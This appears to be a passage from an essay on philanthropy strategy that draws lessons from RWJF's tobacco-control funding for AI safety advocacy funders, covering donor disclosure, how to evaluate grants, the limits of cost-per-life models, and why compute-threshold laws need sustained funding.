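Past hostile record requests and subpoenas also suggest that advocates should write every grant application as if an opponent's lawyer will read it. If they published their donors in advance, opponents would have much less to expose. The late disclosure of its Bloomberg grant hurt the Philippine FDA more than anything in the contract did.

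Coefficient Giving is well placed to avoid RWJF's biggest failure as an evaluator, which was asking what its money had caused only after spending most of it. It could record now which applicants it narrowly turned down, and check in a few years whether they found other money and did the work anyway. To evaluate its influence on laws, it could ask officials what persuaded them, as Soskis recommended for tobacco, while they still remember.

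The cost-per-life estimates used for tobacco control do not carry over to AI safety advocacy. SimSmoke at least starts from a known number of smokers and a measured death rate. Nobody can count how many people would have died in a catastrophe that did not happen, and a model of how likely it was would mostly reflect the modeler's opinions.

RWJF's plan for ending its tobacco control funding is also a poor guide for AI safety funders. Smoking bans outlasted its grants, but AI rules go out of date faster. A law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power may miss dangerous ones within a few years, as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. As with cigarette taxes, advocates have to keep proposing amendments, and they will need funding for as long as the technology keeps changing.
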